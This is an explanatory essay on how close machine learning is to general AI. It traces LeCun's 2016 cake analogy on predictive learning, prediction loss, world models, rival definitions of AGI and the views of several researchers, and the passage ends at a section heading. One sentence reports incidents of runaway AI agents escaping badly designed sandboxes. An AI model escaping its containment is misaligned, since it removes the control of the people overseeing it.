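# How far machine learning is from general AI, and whether learning to predict the world is the main remaining obstacle

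## The 2016 claim about unsupervised learning and the terms it uses

General AI, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), is AI that can do roughly the full range of cognitive work that people can. Most attempts to build it rely on machine learning. Instead of writing out the rules a program should follow, engineers let an algorithm adjust the program's internal numbers, called parameters, until the program does better on example data. Researchers disagree about how far this method is from general AI, and much of the disagreement is about prediction. Some think the main thing machines lacked was the ability to learn to predict what comes next, whether in a text, in a video or after their own actions. The best-known statement of that view is a short comment from March 2016 by Yann LeCun, who then directed AI research at Facebook and taught at New York University.

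### The Go match and LeCun's reply

LeCun was reacting to the victory that month of AlphaGo, a program from Google's subsidiary DeepMind, over Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest Go players, by four games to one. Go had been hard for computers because it has far too many possible sequences of moves to try them all. Google's *AlphaGo* (2016), a blog post from that January, put Go's search space at more than a googol (10^100) times that of chess.

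On 12 March, after AlphaGo's third straight win decided the match, mikejuk argued on the technology site Slashdot that "we don't need any big new breakthroughs to get to true AI". In *Alpha Go Takes the Match, 3-0*, he reasoned that AlphaGo contained nothing dramatically new, because it combined a deep neural network (many layers of simple numerical units) with learning from reward, and both ideas were decades old.

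LeCun called this "completely, utterly, ridiculously wrong" in a reply quoted in Information Age's *DeepMind's AlphaGo victory not true AI, says Facebook's AI chief*. He wrote that most human and animal learning is unsupervised. If intelligence were a cake, he said, unsupervised learning would be the cake, supervised learning the icing, and reinforcement learning the cherry. Researchers knew how to make the icing and the cherry but not the cake, and until they learned to make it they could not "even think of getting to true AI". He added that this was only an obstacle people knew about, and asked, "What about all the ones we don't know about?"

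Neither man defined "true AI". Slashdot readers noticed this and argued about the definition in the comments. One thought it required consciousness, while another thought it required a machine that could refuse an instruction to play Go and work on curing cancer instead.

### Three kinds of learning

In supervised learning, a person supplies the right answers. LeCun (2019), in *Energy-Based Approaches To Representation Learning*, uses pictures of planes and cars as an example. If the machine outputs "car" for a photo labelled "plane", the algorithm adjusts the parameters to make "plane" slightly more likely next time. This works well for classifying images or transcribing speech, provided someone has labelled a great many samples.

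In reinforcement learning, a machine tries actions without being told which are correct, and the algorithm makes rewarded behaviour more frequent. A program learning an Atari game, for instance, sees the screen, moves the joystick and gets the score. Learning this way is slow. According to LeCun's slides, a good program of the time needed 18 million frames, or 83 hours of play, to reach a level that people reach in 15 minutes.

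Unsupervised learning, as LeCun used the term, needs neither labels nor rewards. For example, a machine can learn by guessing a hidden word from the rest of the sentence. The hidden word is the correct answer, so any text can serve as training material. Meta AI's *Self-supervised learning* (2021), a post by LeCun and his colleague Ishan Misra, uses the sentence "The (blank) chases the (blank) in the savanna". To fill the blanks well, a machine has to learn that lions and cheetahs chase antelope in the savanna, and that cats chase mice elsewhere.

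AlphaGo first learned from recorded games between humans (the icing), then improved by reinforcement learning (the cherry). In a post reproduced by Digital Strategy Consulting (2016), LeCun congratulated DeepMind and asked whether it could manage without the human games. Slashdot's *DeepMind's Go-Playing AI Doesn't Need Human Help To Beat Us Anymore* reports that by October 2017 DeepMind had done so with a stronger program, AlphaGo Zero. Reinforcement learning alone was therefore enough for Go. It is doubtful how much this counts against LeCun's claim, because Go has exact rules and a program can play itself as often as its owners can pay for. ELF OpenGo, Facebook's own Go program, played 20 million games against itself on 2,000 graphics processors over two weeks, and a machine learning to drive could not practise like that on a real road.

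Reinforcement learning specialists also responded to the cake analogy. Synced's *Yann LeCun Cake Analogy 2.0* (2019) reports that DeepMind researchers drew a cake covered in cherries, and that Pieter Abbeel of Berkeley showed the picture at a conference in 2017. Abbeel argued that rewards need not be rare. In hindsight experience replay, the algorithm treats whatever the machine achieved as if it had been the goal, so a failed attempt at one thing becomes a successful example of another. This weakens the objection that reward carries too little information, at least where the goal can be restated in that way.

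"Unsupervised" was a poor name for what LeCun meant, because it covers any method that finds patterns in unlabelled data, including methods that only sort similar items into groups. He was already writing "predictive/unsupervised" on slides from January 2017, and in February 2019 he changed the term in his cake analogy to "self-supervised". He and Misra later explained that "unsupervised" suggests learning with no supervision, even though a machine that predicts hidden parts of its data gets far more feedback than one that learns from labels or rewards. "Predictive learning" is the plainest name. Its largest application today is pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a language model, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a huge body of text.

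### Prediction loss

To train a predictor, one needs a number for how badly it predicts. For language models that number is the prediction loss, which researchers also call cross-entropy or log-perplexity: the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what actually came next. For a text of *N* tokens,

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\log p(x_t \mid x_1,\ldots,x_{t-1})$$

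where $x_t$ is the token at position *t* and *p* is the model's probability for it, given everything before it. Lower is better.

Suppose the text is "The lion chased the zebra", each word is one token, and two models start from the first word. The probabilities below are invented. The loss is in bits because the logarithms are base 2.

| Word that came next | Model A's probability | Cost in bits | Model B's probability | Cost in bits |
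|---|---|---|---|---|
| lion | 1/16 | 4 | 1/16 | 4 |
| chased | 1/4 | 2 | 1/4 | 2 |
| the | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
| zebra | 1/8 | 3 | 1/2 | 1 |
| **Average (the loss)** | | **2.5** | | **2.0** |

A loss of 2.5 bits means that model A was on average as uncertain as someone choosing among 2^2.5, or about 5.7, equally likely words. For model B the figure is 4. (Researchers mostly use natural logarithms, which turn 2.5 and 2.0 into about 1.73 and 1.39.)

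The difference in loss between the models comes entirely from the last word. Both models have learned enough grammar to predict a noun there, but B better predicts what lions eat. In a longer text, where few words depend on the diet of lions, the same knowledge would shift the average by much less than half a bit, so a small drop in loss can reflect one or more real gains in knowledge. Because of the logarithm, confident mistakes also add a lot to the loss. A model that gave "zebra" a probability of 1 in 1,024 would have a loss of 10 bits on that word, and its average would rise to 4.25. No model can reduce its loss on ordinary text to zero, because many words besides "lion" could follow "The".

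### World models and common sense

LeCun set out his claim at more length in January 2017, at a conference on beneficial AI in Asilomar, California. In his slides, *A Path to AI*, he argued that machines lack common sense, that to acquire it they must learn how the world works by observing it, and that predictive learning is "the missing link".

Observation is supposed to produce a world model, an internal model that predicts how a situation will change, including in response to the agent's own actions. In the design shown in the slides, one component estimates the present state of the world from the senses, and another, the actor, proposes actions. The world model serves as a simulator that predicts what each action would lead to. A critic estimates how bad each result would be, and the agent takes the action whose predicted result is least bad. For example, a robot about to shove a glass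 across a table would first simulate the shove, predict that the glass would end up on the floor, and push more gently.

LeCun views common sense as the result of having such a model. He took an example from a well-known type of language test: "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too large". Here "it" refers to the trophy, but replacing "large" with "small" makes "it" refer to the suitcase. The grammar is the same in both versions, so a reader has to know how objects fit into containers to tell which is meant. In another of his examples, Mike picked up his bag and left the room, and anyone reading this understands that the bag left too.

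He then defined common sense as "the ability to fill in the blanks", and listed very different kinds of blanks, including the hidden part of an image, missing words, past events that one can infer from the present, and the consequences of one's own actions. In 2017 it did little harm to group these together, since machines were poor at most of them. The differences matter more now that language models can fill in missing words. Whether a machine that does this on an enormous scale also learns to predict what would happen if it acted is a separate question, which the definition on the slides doesn't address.

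LeCun acknowledged that uncertainty was the hard part. If a ball may roll left or right, and training penalizes a predictor for every pixel it gets wrong, the prediction with the lowest expected error is the average of the two futures, which shows a faint smear on both sides. This is why predicted video came out blurry. In 2017 he placed his hopes in generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces predictions and a second learns to tell them from real data, though he wrote that "we are far from a complete solution". By 2021 he and Misra could explain why prediction had worked so much better for text. A model can give a probability to every word in a vocabulary, but it cannot list every possible next frame of a video. If their explanation is right, predictive learning is more than one problem, and researchers may have solved it for words but not for pictures.

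### How far away depends on what counts

In January 2016 LeCun organised a symposium in New York on the future of AI. There Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, defined general AI as "one system or one set of systems" that can do everything humans can do, but better. Tegmark (2016) records this definition in *The Future of AI*, along with much disagreement about when general AI might be achieved. Later definitions are more precise, but they conflict with one another.

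OpenAI uses an economic definition of AGI, "autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", as quoted in Kagi News' *OpenAI AGI claim intensifies AI safety debate* (2026). 吴 (2026), in *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？*, traces this definition to the company's 2018 charter and points out that it requires neither consciousness nor humanlike thinking. Applying it requires knowing how much of the world's paid work machines can do better than people, which a test score does not measure.

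Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, take a person as the yardstick. General AI, for them, matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They borrow ten broad abilities from the psychology of intelligence testing, among them reasoning, working memory, visual processing and speed, and give each a tenth of the total. GPT-4, from 2023, got 27% and GPT-5, from 2025, got 57%. Both got nothing at all for storing new long-term memories. The percentages look like a distance, but they depend heavily on how one averages. On general knowledge GPT-4 had full marks in four subjects and zero in the fifth, culture, which makes an ordinary mean of 80. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) uses a geometric mean instead, which multiplies the scores together and so punishes any gap severely, and the 80 becomes 6.3. (A true zero would have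 made it 0; the 6.3 implies that a tiny positive number stood in for it.)

François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI tests, instead measures how efficiently a system picks up a new skill. ARC-AGI-3, the current version, puts a system in unfamiliar game-like environments without telling it the rules or the goal. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, OpenAI's September 2026 model scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only its own notes, and 99.9% with software that also preserved its reasoning between requests. It needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels.

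OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" at the press briefing before GPT-6 Astra's launch, then closed with "Welcome to the AGI era" (Siegler, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, 2026). AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that he gave no definition or test, and that ARC Prize itself warns against taking a top score on ARC-AGI-3 as proof of AGI. The model scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of a mathematics benchmark but 41.4% on AutomationBench, a test of office workflows. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google, interviewed by Musser in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, thinks the question of whether such a model is general AI is years out of date. He considers generality separate from level of skill, and says the early language models were already general, just not very good.

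Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, tested this systematically. He assessed the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many tasks against five families of definition, using evidence from 2024 and 2025. The claim held under definitions based on task performance. It failed under those based on psychometrics, skill acquisition and a scheme of capability levels, and could not be settled under economic definitions without evidence on jobs. He did all the scoring himself and the systems have since improved, so the individual verdicts carry limited weight. The disagreement between the definitions is harder to dismiss, because it arises from their measuring different things. LeCun has meanwhile given up on the term AGI. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder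 and colleagues, 2026), which he co-authored, calls it a flawed concept.

The choice of definition also determines how much an obstacle in video or physical action would matter. Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately leave out motor skills and touch, and vision is only a tenth of their score, so a machine could score close to 100% without being able to do physical tasks such as cooking. The same machine would fall well short of Hassabis's definition. Whether it would meet OpenAI's depends on whether physical work counts, which the wording leaves open, and if it does, on how much valuable work is physical.

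### Three claims in one comment

LeCun's comment of 2016 contains at least three claims, and evidence for one of them need not support the others.

One claim is that no machine will reach general AI without predictive learning. A system that reached it by learning from rewards alone would refute this. AlphaGo Zero is a small example of such learning, confined to one game. The success of language models is consistent with the claim but doesn't establish it, because it shows that prediction can achieve a lot, not that other methods would fail.

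Another is that predictive learning is the bottleneck. This claim is about a particular time, and it was reasonable in 2016. In *Creating Human-Level AI*, a talk at the Asilomar conference, the Montreal researcher Yoshua Bengio (2017) attributed every industrial success of deep learning so far to "pure supervised learning". But a bottleneck can clear, and it can clear for text while remaining for video. Testing whether the claim still holds would mean checking whether better prediction continues to bring better abilities, and whether the remaining failures look like failures of prediction or of something else.

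The last is that more obstacles lie behind this one. As LeCun first put it, this claim is nearly impossible to test, because nobody can check for an obstacle that nobody has named, and only building general AI would refute it. Named obstacles can be checked, and people were naming some at the time. LeCun's reply linked with approval to *Alphago Is Not the Solution to AI*, in which John Langford of Microsoft Research picked out exploration. Programs that learned Atari games tried only small random departures from what they already did, and Langford suspected that this was why they did unimpressively on about a quarter of the games. By September, LeCun's *Obstacles to progress in AI* (2016) listed reasoning, attention and episodic memory (memory for particular events) alongside predictive learning.

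*Beneficial AI 2017* (Conn, 2017) lists a session at Asilomar in which eight researchers, including LeCun, Bengio, Hassabis and Jürgen Schmidhuber, discussed whether human-level AI would happen and which key obstacles remained. The organisers put a video of the discussion online. Bengio's slides from the day before list unsupervised learning first under the heading "What's Missing", followed by discovering underlying causes, planning with predictive models in completely new situations, enough computing power, handling very long time scales, actually understanding language, and representing knowledge so that a machine can learn from a single example.

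Some of the obstacles on the list may not be separate. Understanding language is its own item, but the systems that have come furthest with language got there mostly through predictive learning and more computing power, two other items on the list. The remaining obstacles may or may not turn out to overlap in the same way. LeCun did not expect the list to shrink quickly. In April 2017 he said that researchers were "still quite far" from general AI, and Castellanos (2017), in *Facebook AI Chief Yann LeCun Says Machines Are Decades Away*, reported that he thought it was decades away.

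## What different researchers say is still missing

Language models use predictive learning on a large scale, and researchers have drawn at least six conclusions about what is still missing. Some think predictive learning works for text but not for the physical world. Others think it drives all recent progress and is still improving, or that it was the wrong foundation from the start. Another group thinks the missing ability is abstraction or learning from a few examples. Some expect existing methods to be enough, and some think general AI is already here. One person can hold more than one of these views.

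### Prediction works for text but not for the physical world

LeCun still thinks predictive learning is unsolved for the problems that matter most. He made this case at greatest length in his 2022 position paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*. Its abstract, which Benzon posted on the forum LessWrong, opens with the question of how machines could "learn as efficiently as humans and animals". In slides from April of that year, LeCun (2022) asked everyday versions of the question, such as how teenagers learn to drive with 20 hours of practice.

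One of the three challenges the paper names is getting machines to learn, largely by observation, to represent the world, predict it and act in it. Observation matters because, as Hongzheng Wang notes in a review of the paper, interacting with the real world is expensive and dangerous. For example, a machine that learned about cliffs by trial and error would wreck many cars.

Another challenge is to make reasoning and planning compatible with gradient-based learning, the standard way to train neural networks. This method works out whether a small increase or decrease in each parameter would reduce the error, then changes all the parameters slightly in the better direction. It needs quantities that vary smoothly, but traditional planning programs search through separate options, such as the legal moves in chess, with no smooth variation between them. In LeCun's design, the machine can instead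 start with a rough plan, predict how badly it would turn out, and adjust it in small steps to improve the predicted result.

The remaining challenge is to plan at several levels of abstraction. Somebody travelling to another city decides to take the train before thinking about the stairs at the station, and never plans individual muscle movements. A machine would need predictions at each level, rough ones for the day ahead and detailed ones for the next second.

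Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* describes a design with six modules. Four of them (perception, actor, world model and critic) were in LeCun's 2017 slides. The other two are a short-term memory and a configurator, which adjusts the other modules to the task. The world model would be a JEPA (joint embedding predictive architecture), which predicts an abstract summary of the missing data instead of the data itself.

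LeCun left Meta in November 2025, after 12 years, and co-founded Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs to build world models. It has raised over $1 billion, according to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026), and LeCun is its executive chairman. French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE* (2026) reports that AMI is based in Paris. LeCun gave two reasons for leaving Meta. One was that during 2025 it turned its AI organisation towards catching up on language models. Meta believed that making these models bigger would lead to general AI, and he rejects that. The other was that the uses he foresees for world models are industrial, such as controlling power plants and drug manufacturing, and Meta doesn't sell to factories.

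LeCun said at Davos in January 2026 that "language is easy", as Kahn (2026) reports in *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is*. At Brown in April, he called existing systems "completely helpless when it comes to the physical world". He argues that to act sensibly, an agent has to predict the results of its actions, and he thinks almost none of the agents built on language models can do so. In a Paris talk covered by The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT* (2026), he said that if you drop a bottle, you know it will fall and perhaps splash, but you can't predict every droplet. He argued that a machine that tries to predict everything will fail, so machines have to learn which details to ignore.

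According to IT之家's *AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026), LeCun granted in Seoul in October that predicting the next word works very well for programming and mathematics, where sequences are predictable, but said that most information about the real world is much harder to predict. Later that month he and Randall Balestriero published a study. According to Cadot's *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve que la taille d'un LLM* (2026), they say in it that a small model with good data forms a better picture of the world than a language model 660 times its size.

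LeCun's favourite evidence is that there are no domestic robots and no cars that drive themselves everywhere, although teenagers learn to drive in a few hours. This is evidence of a real gap, but the gap may not be in prediction. Household robots also need good hands, long-lasting batteries and an affordable price, and car companies have to worry about lawsuits. Calling language easy is also a judgement made in hindsight. In 2017 LeCun used a sentence about a trophy and a suitcase to show what machines without common sense could not do, but language models now handle such sentences well.

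A robot that coped with unfamiliar kitchens, using a model that had learned mostly from text and still images, would be strong evidence against LeCun's view. He doesn't expect to be proved right soon either. He said at Brown that, at the very best, people might be convinced within five years that they are "on a good path" to human intelligence. This outlook also shapes his view of the risks. Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, reports that he blames recent incidents with runaway AI agents on badly designed sandboxes, the enclosures meant to contain them.

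### Better prediction as the engine of progress

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, agrees with LeCun that intelligence comes mostly from learning to predict, but he thinks the current approach already works. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Pachocki writes that the many techniques in modern AI are "mostly harnessing the intelligence coming from a much simpler and less interpretable process". That process is training a compressor, or equivalently a predictor, on a very large amount of data.

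Compression and prediction are equivalent because a good compressor gives shorter codes to text it predicts is more likely. In the earlier example of the lion and the zebra, once the first word is known, storing the other four takes about 10 bits with model A and about 8 with model B, the better predictor. Tommy He's *tufazip* (2026) compressed a billion bytes of Wikipedia into about 105 million, including the decoder, using a small language model that keeps learning to predict the text as it compresses it.

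This position is attractive because a single number, the model's loss, seems to track many abilities that nobody trained for separately. Huxiu's *OpenAI首席科学家称深度学习研究或于2027年前后出现「雪崩式」加速* (2026) reports that OpenAI had been trying its models on open mathematics problems for more than a year when, at a certain level of loss, solutions began to appear one after another in the company's Slack threads. It adds that Pachocki thinks research on deep learning itself could see a similar avalanche around 2027. Loss is also still falling. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) finds that OpenAI's loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than in the years before.

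In *An Alien Mind* (2026), Pachocki recalls that early results from RLSlow, a mid-2023 project, convinced him that OpenAI could scale up the training of reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. He describes this as "unlocking the capability of pretrained models to form their own chains of thought". He doesn't deny that reward matters, but "unlocking" implies that the ability was mostly there already. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, similarly says that pretraining gives the model knowledge, later training lets it access that knowledge, and the software around the model lets it apply it. LeCun's cake analogy also attributes most learning to prediction and only a little to reward. If Pachocki is right, models have been learning this way from text and code for years.

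The timing, however, is a problem for Pachocki's position. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that OpenAI's loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although the models became far more useful. He concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from later stages of training and the shift to reasoning models. Reward training may have drawn on knowledge that the models had already gained from prediction, but that explanation would fit almost any result. A better test is whether the large drop in loss during 2026 brings abilities that more reward training on the older models would not have brought. If loss kept falling and new abilities stopped appearing, that would be strong evidence against Pachocki's position.

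It's also a limited guide to which abilities will come next. Mowshowitz quotes a remark by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of loss.

### Learning from reward and experience

Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for work on reinforcement learning, and David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project, think an intelligent machine should not be built mainly on imitating human data, even if imitation works well at first. In their essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they argue that in mathematics, coding and science "the knowledge extracted from human data is rapidly approaching a limit". New discoveries are by definition not in the data, so a machine has to make them by trying things.

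They support this with a thought experiment. An AI that had learned to reason from human thought of 5,000 years ago might explain physical events in terms of spirits, and one that had learned from the thought of 300 years ago would use Newtonian mechanics. People moved from spirits to Newtonian mechanics by making predictions, running experiments and noticing when they were wrong. A machine that only imitates our reasoning copies our mistakes too.

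They also criticize a common way of using reward, in which people rate a model's answers. A rater can judge whether a cake recipe looks good, but someone has to bake the cake to find out whether the recipe works. Silver and Sutton therefore want rewards to come from the world, for example from exam results, heart rates or carbon dioxide levels. They also want agents to learn over months or years in one continuous stream of experience, whereas language models mostly start each conversation afresh. This ability to keep learning after training has ended, without losing what was learned before, is called continual learning.

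Their main example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system for proving theorems. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians, then generated a hundred million more by trial and error, with a proof checker supplying the reward. The result is impressive, but it only partly supports their argument, because the system needed the human proofs to get started. A program that makes random attempts at a hard theorem almost never succeeds, so it rarely gets a reward to learn from. Learning to predict first gives it a starting point from which some attempts succeed.

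Sutton has been harsher about language models in interviews. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in September 2025 that these models learn to predict what a person would say rather than what will happen. LeCun would agree with much of this. Both want a machine that predicts the consequences of its own actions, but they disagree about what should drive it. Wollowski (2024), summarising the 2022 paper, quotes LeCun's hope for machines whose behaviour comes from "intrinsic objectives" rather than from outside programs, supervision or rewards.

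Silver has since founded a company based on his view. NeuronFeed's *Ineffable Intelligence vs Perplexity* describes Ineffable Intelligence, which started in London in 2026, as building a "superlearner" that would reach superintelligence through reinforcement learning. A general agent that learned this way with little or no human data would be the best evidence for his view. It would count against his view if such agents never got beyond games and proofs, where answers are easy to check, while models that began with human text kept making discoveries. The mathematical discoveries of 2026 are consistent with both views, because the leading models get both pretraining and a great deal of reward training.

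### Abstraction, symbols and learning from a few examples

Other researchers think that neither more prediction nor more reward will supply what is missing. They disagree about what that is, but most start from the observation that people learn new things from very little data.

In *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2017), Brenden Lake and three colleagues compare how people and a DeepMind program learn Frostbite, an Atari game in which the player builds an igloo by jumping between ice floes. The program had about 924 hours of play to learn the game, and the human player had two. The researchers were equally interested in what people can do once they know the game. Someone asked to get the lowest possible score, or to finish just before time runs out, can do it immediately, while the program would need retraining. Lake and his colleagues attribute this to people building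 causal models, made of parts that they can recombine for a new purpose.

François Chollet argues for measuring how efficiently a system learns, and not just how well it scores, because high scores can mislead. With enough training data, a developer can make a system skilled at almost any task, much as a student can do well in an exam by memorising all the past papers. In his view, intelligence can be measured only with tasks that neither the system nor its developers have prepared for, so he created the ARC-AGI tests.

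Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of neural networks, also thinks AI needs world models, but he wants a different kind from LeCun's. Worden (2026), in *AI and World Models*, quotes him as writing that "without world models, you cannot achieve reliability". Marcus means "persistent, stable, updatable" representations of particular things and their properties, more like a physics engine in a computer game than a neural network. For example, a program would record that a glass is on the table, and the record wouldn't change until something moved the glass. LeCun's world model would be a neural network whose internal state doesn't need to be readable by people.

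Worden argues for the explicit kind by comparing large neural networks to a program that multiplies by looking up answers in an enormous table of unknown origin. Even if the program passes 120 tests, nobody can be sure it will get the next multiplication right, since the only theory of the program is the table itself. By contrast, we understand an ordinary calculator's method and can prove that it works for all numbers. Worden concludes that the world model has to consist of symbols or conventional software. This is a decent argument about certifying that a system is safe, but a weak one about what machines can achieve, because human brains have general intelligence and nobody has a tractable theory of them either.

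In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger test how well symbolic methods work without neural networks. Their program, AlexNot, looks for short programs that explain each puzzle in ARC-AGI-2. It solved 13.33% of the public evaluation puzzles, at $0.000035 each. Combined with the neural system that won the previous year's contest, it reached 31.53% on the contest leaderboard, higher than either scored alone. So symbolic search adds something, at least for small systems with small budgets. Solving 13% of a puzzle set is still far from general AI, and Case and Danger don't want the field to return to purely symbolic methods.

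Ilya Sutskever's view matters because he helped start the race to build bigger models. He was OpenAI's chief scientist before Pachocki and now runs Safe Superintelligence, a company he co-founded. In a November 2025 interview, also with Patel, he described an age of research up to 2020, an age of scaling until 2025, and now another age of research with much bigger computers. He said the basic problem is that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He compared existing models to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes superb at it, but has a worse career than another student who practises for 100 hours and does well. He said the models have had even more practice than the first student.

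Evidence against these views has been building up. GPT-6 Astra needed few actions on Chollet's own ARC-AGI-3. In 2023, Lake himself and Marco Baroni showed that an ordinary neural network could learn to recombine words in new ways about as systematically as people do, if it was trained on many small tasks of that sort. Marcus can reply that modern systems write and run code, which is symbolic, and he has already presented this as a vindication. But if using a calculator or a proof checker counts as having symbols, current systems already have the ingredient he says is missing, and his disagreement with the AI companies is much smaller.

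### Hassabis's short list

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, takes a middle position. At Davos in January 2026 he said that AI was "nowhere near" human level, but that general AI had a 50% chance of arriving within the decade. In a later talk he added, "Maybe we need one or two more breakthroughs." Kahn reports that Hassabis listed these gaps: learning from just a few examples, learning continuously, better long-term memory, and better reasoning and planning.

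That list includes continuous learning, which Silver and Sutton want; learning from few examples, which concerns Lake and Chollet; and planning, which concerns LeCun. Unlike them, Hassabis expects to add these abilities to something like existing systems instead of starting again. For him, general AI must still have the full range of human cognitive abilities, including those of the greatest scientists and artists. It would need to come up with important conjectures as well as prove them, so the proofs of 2026 don't meet his standard by themselves.

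### No new idea may be needed

In a 2016 essay, *Prosaic AI alignment*, Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, raised the possibility that people could build general AI without learning anything fundamentally new about how intelligence works. He called this "prosaic" AI. He suggested that a large neural network might reproduce quick human judgements, and that adding simple components such as memory and attention, plus some variant of reinforcement learning, might be enough. He thought this was plausible enough for safety researchers to prepare for, though he wasn't predicting it would happen. He argued that they could start at once because the methods already existed.

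Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, treats something similar as his main expectation. In a 2017 document he called it the "big blob of compute" hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, clever techniques matter little, and progress depends on computing power, the amount and breadth of data, training time, and an objective that keeps giving results as it is scaled up. Predicting text is one such objective and earning rewards is another, so Amodei doesn't have to choose between Pachocki's view and Sutton's. At Davos he said he expected "Nobel-level" research from AI in several fields within two years.

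The best argument for the position is the record of the last ten years. Critics have repeatedly said that some ability would need a new idea, and larger models trained in familiar ways have then acquired it. In a post that Huxiu summarises, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, extends the argument to what remains. He starts from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which the best mathematicians had failed to find for over 150 years. He argues that the hardest problems in most other fields demand less intelligence, even if they also need experiments and data. He concludes that what is still missing is specialist know-how, engineering and experiments, not intelligence.

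Wang's argument depends on ranking all tasks on a single scale of difficulty, so that whoever can do the hardest can do the rest. LeCun's examples suggest otherwise, since almost any adult can clear a table but almost none can prove a theorem. Mathematics also has an unusual advantage because a computer can check a proof, whereas a biologist may wait months for an experiment and then not know why it failed. Nobody knows yet how much of the remaining work can be checked as easily as a proof.

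The position is hard to refute because nobody has defined "new idea". The people at OpenAI who used reinforcement learning to train models to reason saw it as a breakthrough, but it also combined two familiar methods. A fairer test would be to pick an ability in advance, such as learning on the job over several months. If that ability didn't improve through several generations of bigger models and longer training, then improved suddenly with an unfamiliar method, Amodei and Wang would have been wrong. OpenAI's leaders don't seem to expect progress to stall like this. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman want AI companies to agree on limits to how smart superintelligence gets, with safeguards in place before each increase.

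### General AI as something already achieved

Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks of the University of California, San Diego, argue that general AI already exists by reasonable standards, including Alan Turing's. Their article, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence? The evidence is clear*, appeared in *Nature* in February 2026.

They argue largely by removing requirements that we don't apply to people. No human is good at everything, so general intelligence can't require perfection or expertise in every field. It doesn't require a capable body either. Stephen Hawking communicated through text and a synthetic voice, and nobody thought him less intelligent for it. How a system learned, and how much data it took, shouldn't matter if it can now do the work. They conclude that general intelligence requires only breadth and adequate depth, and that language models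 have both. Altman has said something similar, that we are already moving past human-level AI towards superintelligence.

Marcus and others rejected the conclusion, arguing that approximating human answers on tests is not the same as understanding. But it is hard to explain results that no human had produced before as approximations of human answers. A better objection is that Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 a zero for long-term memory, and a worker who forgot each day's events overnight would soon lose most jobs. Chen and his colleagues could answer that a person with severe amnesia is still generally intelligent. That seems right, but it shows that they use the term for a kind of mind, while Hassabis uses it for everything people can do. On their definition, the only evidence against them would be an ordinary mental task that people learn easily and these systems could not learn at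 all. Even if they are right, LeCun's question of why the same systems can't clear a table is still unanswered.

### What each position predicts

Mathematical arguments mostly concern whether prediction could be enough in principle, and surveys record opinion, so neither is likely to decide between the six positions. Other kinds of evidence are more useful because the positions suggest different results. Most of the entries below are inferences from the arguments of each position's supporters, not forecasts those supporters have made.

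| Position | Prediction loss | Text models' grasp of the physical world | Video and robots | Comparison with children | Failures of current systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solved for text only (LeCun) | Keeps falling, with little gain in physical skill | Shallow, and fails in unfamiliar situations | Predicting abstract summaries beats language models at planning | Children gain much more from watching than models do from reading | Mostly in physical tasks |
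| Better prediction drives progress (Pachocki) | New abilities appear as it falls | Improves as loss falls | Larger and better predictors improve here too | The gap in efficiency narrows as algorithms improve | Shrink with each better pretrained model |
| Reward and experience (Sutton, Silver) | Matters less over time than reward training | Covers what people say, not what happens | Robots learn more by acting than by watching | Children's own trial and error matters most | Worst where a system can't try things or keep learning |
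| Something else (Lake, Chollet, Marcus, Sutskever) | Falls without fixing generalisation | Breaks when familiar parts appear in new combinations | Video models share the weaknesses of text models | Children keep a large lead in learning from few examples | Strange errors on simple but new problems |
| No new idea needed (Amodei, Wang; Christiano as a possibility) | Falls, and reward training adds to the gains | Becomes good enough with scale | Known methods work, given enough data | Inefficient learning matters little if data is plentiful | Close one by one without a new method |
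| Already here (Chen and colleagues) | Doesn't affect the conclusion | Already adequate by human standards | Not needed for general intelligence | How a system learned is irrelevant | No worse in kind than the gaps in a person's abilities |

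## Mathematical arguments about prediction and general intelligence

LeCun and Pachocki think that intelligence comes mostly from learning to predict. Mathematicians have studied an idealised form of this idea since 1964, when Ray Solomonoff described a predictor that could learn any pattern a computer can produce. If even perfect prediction fell short of general intelligence, better prediction could not be the only thing missing. Other theorems address whether a capable agent needs a model of its world.

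### Prediction and compression

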